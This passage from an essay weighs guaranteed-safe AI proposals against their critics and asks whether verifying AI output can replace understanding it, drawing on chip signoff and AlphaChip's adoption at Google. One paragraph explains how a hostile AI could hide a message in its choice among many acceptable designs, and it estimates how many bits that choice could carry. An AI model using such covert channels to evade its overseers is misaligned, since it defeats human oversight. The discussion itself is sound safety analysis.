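Chip signoff has similar parts. The delay tables belong to the world model, the timing constraints are a specification, and the timing tool is a verifier.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was made, so the AI can remain a black box. People don't have to understand the proof either. Dalrymple and colleagues say people can trust it if they understand the proof checker, which needs only a few hundred lines of code. They do want people to understand the world model, because the guarantee may be worthless if the model is wrong. They think this may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

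### Faults that a buyer doesn't notice

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks checking is much harder than this suggests. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) contrasts Wentworth's views with those of Paul Christiano, who, by Wentworth's account, expects people to delegate much of AI safety work to AI systems. Wentworth suspects that most ordinary purchases, such as keyboards, chairs and refrigerators, are bad in ways that buyers never notice but would gladly pay to fix. Companies have little reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. Wentworth expects delegated safety research to have similar hidden faults, because people don't fully know what they want or what to look for.

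In the comments, Wentworth adds that nobody could write a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for a particular person's long-term values. The objection applies to thresholds as well as to optimality. A buyer can easily check whether a refrigerator stays below 5 °C, but may not think to set a limit for noise until it is running in the kitchen. The layperson who checks Wei's website has the same problem, since a site can work perfectly and still leak its users' passwords.

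Several commenters defend delegation. One says that buyers have limited time and need products that improve their lives, not the best possible ones. When this commenter looked into popular products, most of the surprises were clever ideas rather than hidden faults. Both sides offer only impressions, and a fair test would require detailed research into many randomly chosen products.

Checking can also be harder than making in a strict mathematical sense. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. In a milder example from chip design, a tool can easily produce an equivalent circuit through a series of swaps that each preserve the circuit's function, but someone who receives only the first and last circuits has to solve a coNP-complete problem to confirm that they are equivalent.

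The checker can avoid much of this difficulty by rejecting anything too hard to check. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, makes this point in a comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He says we don't need to verify every possible program, because we can design our systems so that verification is possible. The circuit tool, for instance, could record its swaps as a certificate.

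AI safety researcher Jan Leike suggests in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a second AI could point out possible bugs, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding one. Such a critic might also help find missing requirements. If it asked the buyer about noise, the buyer would know the answer at once, but still couldn't tell how many other questions the critic had failed to ask.

Whether checking is easier than making matters mostly for the resources required, since a slow check can be as good as a fast one. Finding those resources becomes a serious problem when AI produces more than people can check, as with the AI-written papers now reaching journals. Monperrus therefore advises that we "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" and calls for automated checking. Chip companies already check layouts automatically, so checking a thousand layouts a day from a placer would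 mainly require more computers.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Wentworth's doubts are mostly about specifications. A company that outsources part of an app could in principle demand a proof that the code meets its requirements, but Wentworth argues that stating those requirements in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code.

Some properties are much easier to specify than others. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to specify that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, we would have to describe every system it might contact, including faults nobody has found yet.

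Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a convenient substitute for "harm" may match our judgement in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it, so the specification may have to be very accurate. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of what Young calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone isn't decisive, because equivalence checkers handle most real circuits even though their problem is just as hard in the worst case. A requirement nobody has thought of is a more serious obstacle, and faster computers don't remove it.

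Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, narrows its scope in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann thinks it suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, finds this frustrating. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he says that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Both sides accept that people can specify some software exactly. Their main disagreement about specifications seems to be how much of the danger from AI such specifications could cover.

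Even a perfect specification may allow many acceptable designs, and a hostile AI could hide a message in its choice among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This wouldn't work for macro placement. If all of the roughly 10^388 arrangements of Ariane's macros were acceptable, the choice of one could carry about 1,290 bits. Requiring the best arrangement would remove most of this freedom, but nobody can prove which one is best.

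### Does the model match the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. In 2021, NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars with formally verified software. The verification covered bugs in the code, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

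Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Dickson says that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating a whole body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. A program could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any sequence that might help the virus get in, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Engineers make the same trade-off in timing analysis, where they accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real violations.

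The reply shows that exact prediction isn't necessary, but the proposed check covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had also mentioned the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which could put harmful DNA directly into a cell even if the sequence had passed the protein check. Omohundro prefers a simpler rule that lets the machine make only sequences on an approved list. That rule is easy to state, but biologists still have to decide which sequences are safe enough to list.

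In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model and a specification don't solve the problem but move it, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also give a simple way to allow for error. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

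(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. As one remedy, they suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, then verifying it again or shutting it down. They also recommend monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong.

Omohundro cites semiconductor design rules as a success, saying they give strong guarantees that chips behave as intended. This overstates what the rules do, since a layout can obey all of them and still contain the wrong circuit or a hotspot. But signoff as a whole shows that a model of a physical process can be good enough to rely on, at least after decades of measurements and when designers keep to circuits the model covers.

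### Who bears the cost of an error?

A chip company pays for its own respins, so it has good reason to improve its checks after each failure. The refrigerator maker in Wentworth's example has much less reason, because the buyer is left with the faulty refrigerator. Most of the people harmed by a dangerous virus would have had no say in what the check covered. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error might be acceptable for a chip but not for the virus.

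Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through public deliberation, and to make developers prove that they meet it. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove this for the most serious risks.

### Later work on guaranteed safe AI

The British research agency ARIA funds work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so quickly. The programme had concentrated on controlling physical systems but now also covers software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall is much closer than a DNA machine to Dickson's examples of what works.

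Ammann (2026), now the programme's director, says in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to understand and audit those carefully. Ammann also lists one of Dickson's objections as an open problem: someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

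Even the proposal's supporters don't think checks can replace all understanding. A check lets people do without understanding the design, but somebody still has to understand what the check requires and assumes. For comparison, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers had to learn how loads and materials behave in general. An inspector who knows this can check a bridge without knowing why its designer chose four arches instead of five.

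### What understanding adds when every check passes

Knowing the reasons for a layout can still be useful, most obviously when engineers have to change it. Suppose a memory has to grow by 10% late in a project. If the engineers know from a note that the memory sits beside the multiplier because the two exchange data on every clock tick, they can keep them together and move something else. Without the note, they can try several moves and rerun the checks, or run the placer again. The note is less useful if a new layout takes only a few hours, as it may with a learned placer. But a new run might move every macro, and the team would lose any later work that depended on the old positions.

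An engineer's reasons for a layout can also reveal a requirement that the checks miss. Suppose an engineer puts two units that draw a lot of power side by side because they never run at the same time. The layout passes the voltage check because the test workload also runs them one at a time. A colleague who reads the engineer's reason may know that next year's software will run both at once. If a learned placer produced the same layout, people could miss the assumption because it would only be implicit in the choice of workload.

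Engineers can sometimes learn something for their next design even when the maker of the last one gives no reasons. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, recorded after AlphaChip's inventors had founded a chip-design company, Anna Goldie says that AlphaChip sometimes arranged memories in curves or in a donut shape. Human designers tended to line them up. She says curves can shorten the wires, but people had found such arrangements too complicated and risky to attempt. If she is right, engineers can reuse the idea without an explanation from the network, but someone still had to study the layouts and work out why the shape helped.

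Understanding is less useful for judging whether one layout is better than another. An expert may have an excellent reason for every position and still produce a slower chip than a rival who has none. Comparing the layouts under equal conditions gives better evidence. A proof of optimality sometimes also explains why the solution is best, as with the four blocks in a ring, but nobody could get a simple reason from the certificate for the 85,900-city tour.

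### Why the TPU team hesitated

Google's chip engineers had to decide how far to trust AlphaChip's measured results without being given reasons for its layouts. Goldie and colleagues say that it took a long time to build enough trust for the TPU team to use the layouts, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. They find this reasonable because the team's job is to deliver efficient, reliable chips and it has to avoid unnecessary risks.

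Goldie says in the podcast that the researchers first showed the engineers results for half-perimeter wirelength, the estimate that academic papers used. The engineers were "kind of angry" and said they cared about routed wirelength, congestion, timing, power and area. The two groups then developed a better cost function together, and the researchers showed the engineers new data every week for about two years.

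A person or small team was responsible for each block of the TPU and would be blamed if anything went wrong. These engineers also made their own layouts, so choosing AlphaChip's could look like admitting that their own work was worse. Goldie says AlphaChip's layout had to be better on every metric before the engineers would choose it.

One could see this as prejudice, since the engineers were judging a competitor to their own work and its layouts looked strange. Requiring a win on every metric is also a very high standard. Most customers would probably want a layout that uses 5% less power even if it takes up 0.1% more area.

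There are good reasons to see the engineers' reluctance as caution. They were right about the first metric, so they had grounds to suspect that later ones left something out too. They also had no record of how AlphaChip's layouts performed in manufactured chips. Suppose a new layout would save $1 million, while a serious fault in it would cost $50 million. The layout is worth using only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of such a fault. An engineer who thinks the added risk could be 3 points should refuse, even if every metric is better. After a few working chips, the same engineer might estimate the added risk at half a point and accept.

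The blame system probably made the engineers more cautious than this calculation requires. An engineer who approves a strange layout gets little of the $1 million but could take most of the blame for a failure. The same incentive would make engineers wary of a new colleague's layout, so their caution isn't necessarily prejudice against AI.

Google's blind comparison in 2020 can't settle which reading is right, because it excluded both prejudice and any risk the measurements didn't capture. A better test would be whether the team demanded as much evidence from a new commercial placer, but there seems to be no published answer. According to AlphaChip's inventors, rather than the TPU engineers themselves, data and successful use won the engineers over, and nobody had to explain why each memory was where it was.

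### Two equal layouts

Suppose layouts A and B of the same block pass every check and have equal power, speed and area, but only B comes with a page explaining the position of each macro. Should the engineers prefer B?

Two files that contain exactly the same shapes will produce chips that work equally well, even if only one file comes with a page of reasons for the layout, because the page doesn't change the wires. Engineers would still want to keep the page in case they have to change the layout later.

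If the layouts' shapes differ, the reasons behind a layout can also be evidence about requirements that no check covers. Suppose layouts A and B each have a 4% chance of violating an unwritten requirement, only B comes with reasons, and a reviewer who reads them would notice half of such violations. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong with B, its risk falls to about 2% (0.02/0.98), while A's stays at 4%.

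Written reasons for a layout help only if they are true. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any position, and a reviewer who finds it convincing may look less carefully. But engineers can test many reasons. If the stated reason for placing a memory beside the multiplier is that the path between them has little timing slack, engineers can move the memory 100 µm away and see whether the slack becomes negative. This doesn't show that the maker put it there for that reason, but to adapt the layout, engineers need to know that the path is tight, not how the maker chose the position.

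The engineers could find many of the same facts about layout A. An AI agent could move each macro in turn, rerun the timing analysis and list the paths that fail. The engineers would learn more from this list than from a change in proxy cost, because it would identify the connections that limit each macro's position. The list wouldn't reveal an unstated assumption, such as that two units never run at the same time.

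If everything else is equal, the engineers should choose B, but its advantage may be small. They might reasonably choose A for a 1% saving in power if the block will go into millions of chips and nobody expects to revise it. But if they will have to adapt the block for the next three products, B's page of reasons could easily be worth more than the power saving.
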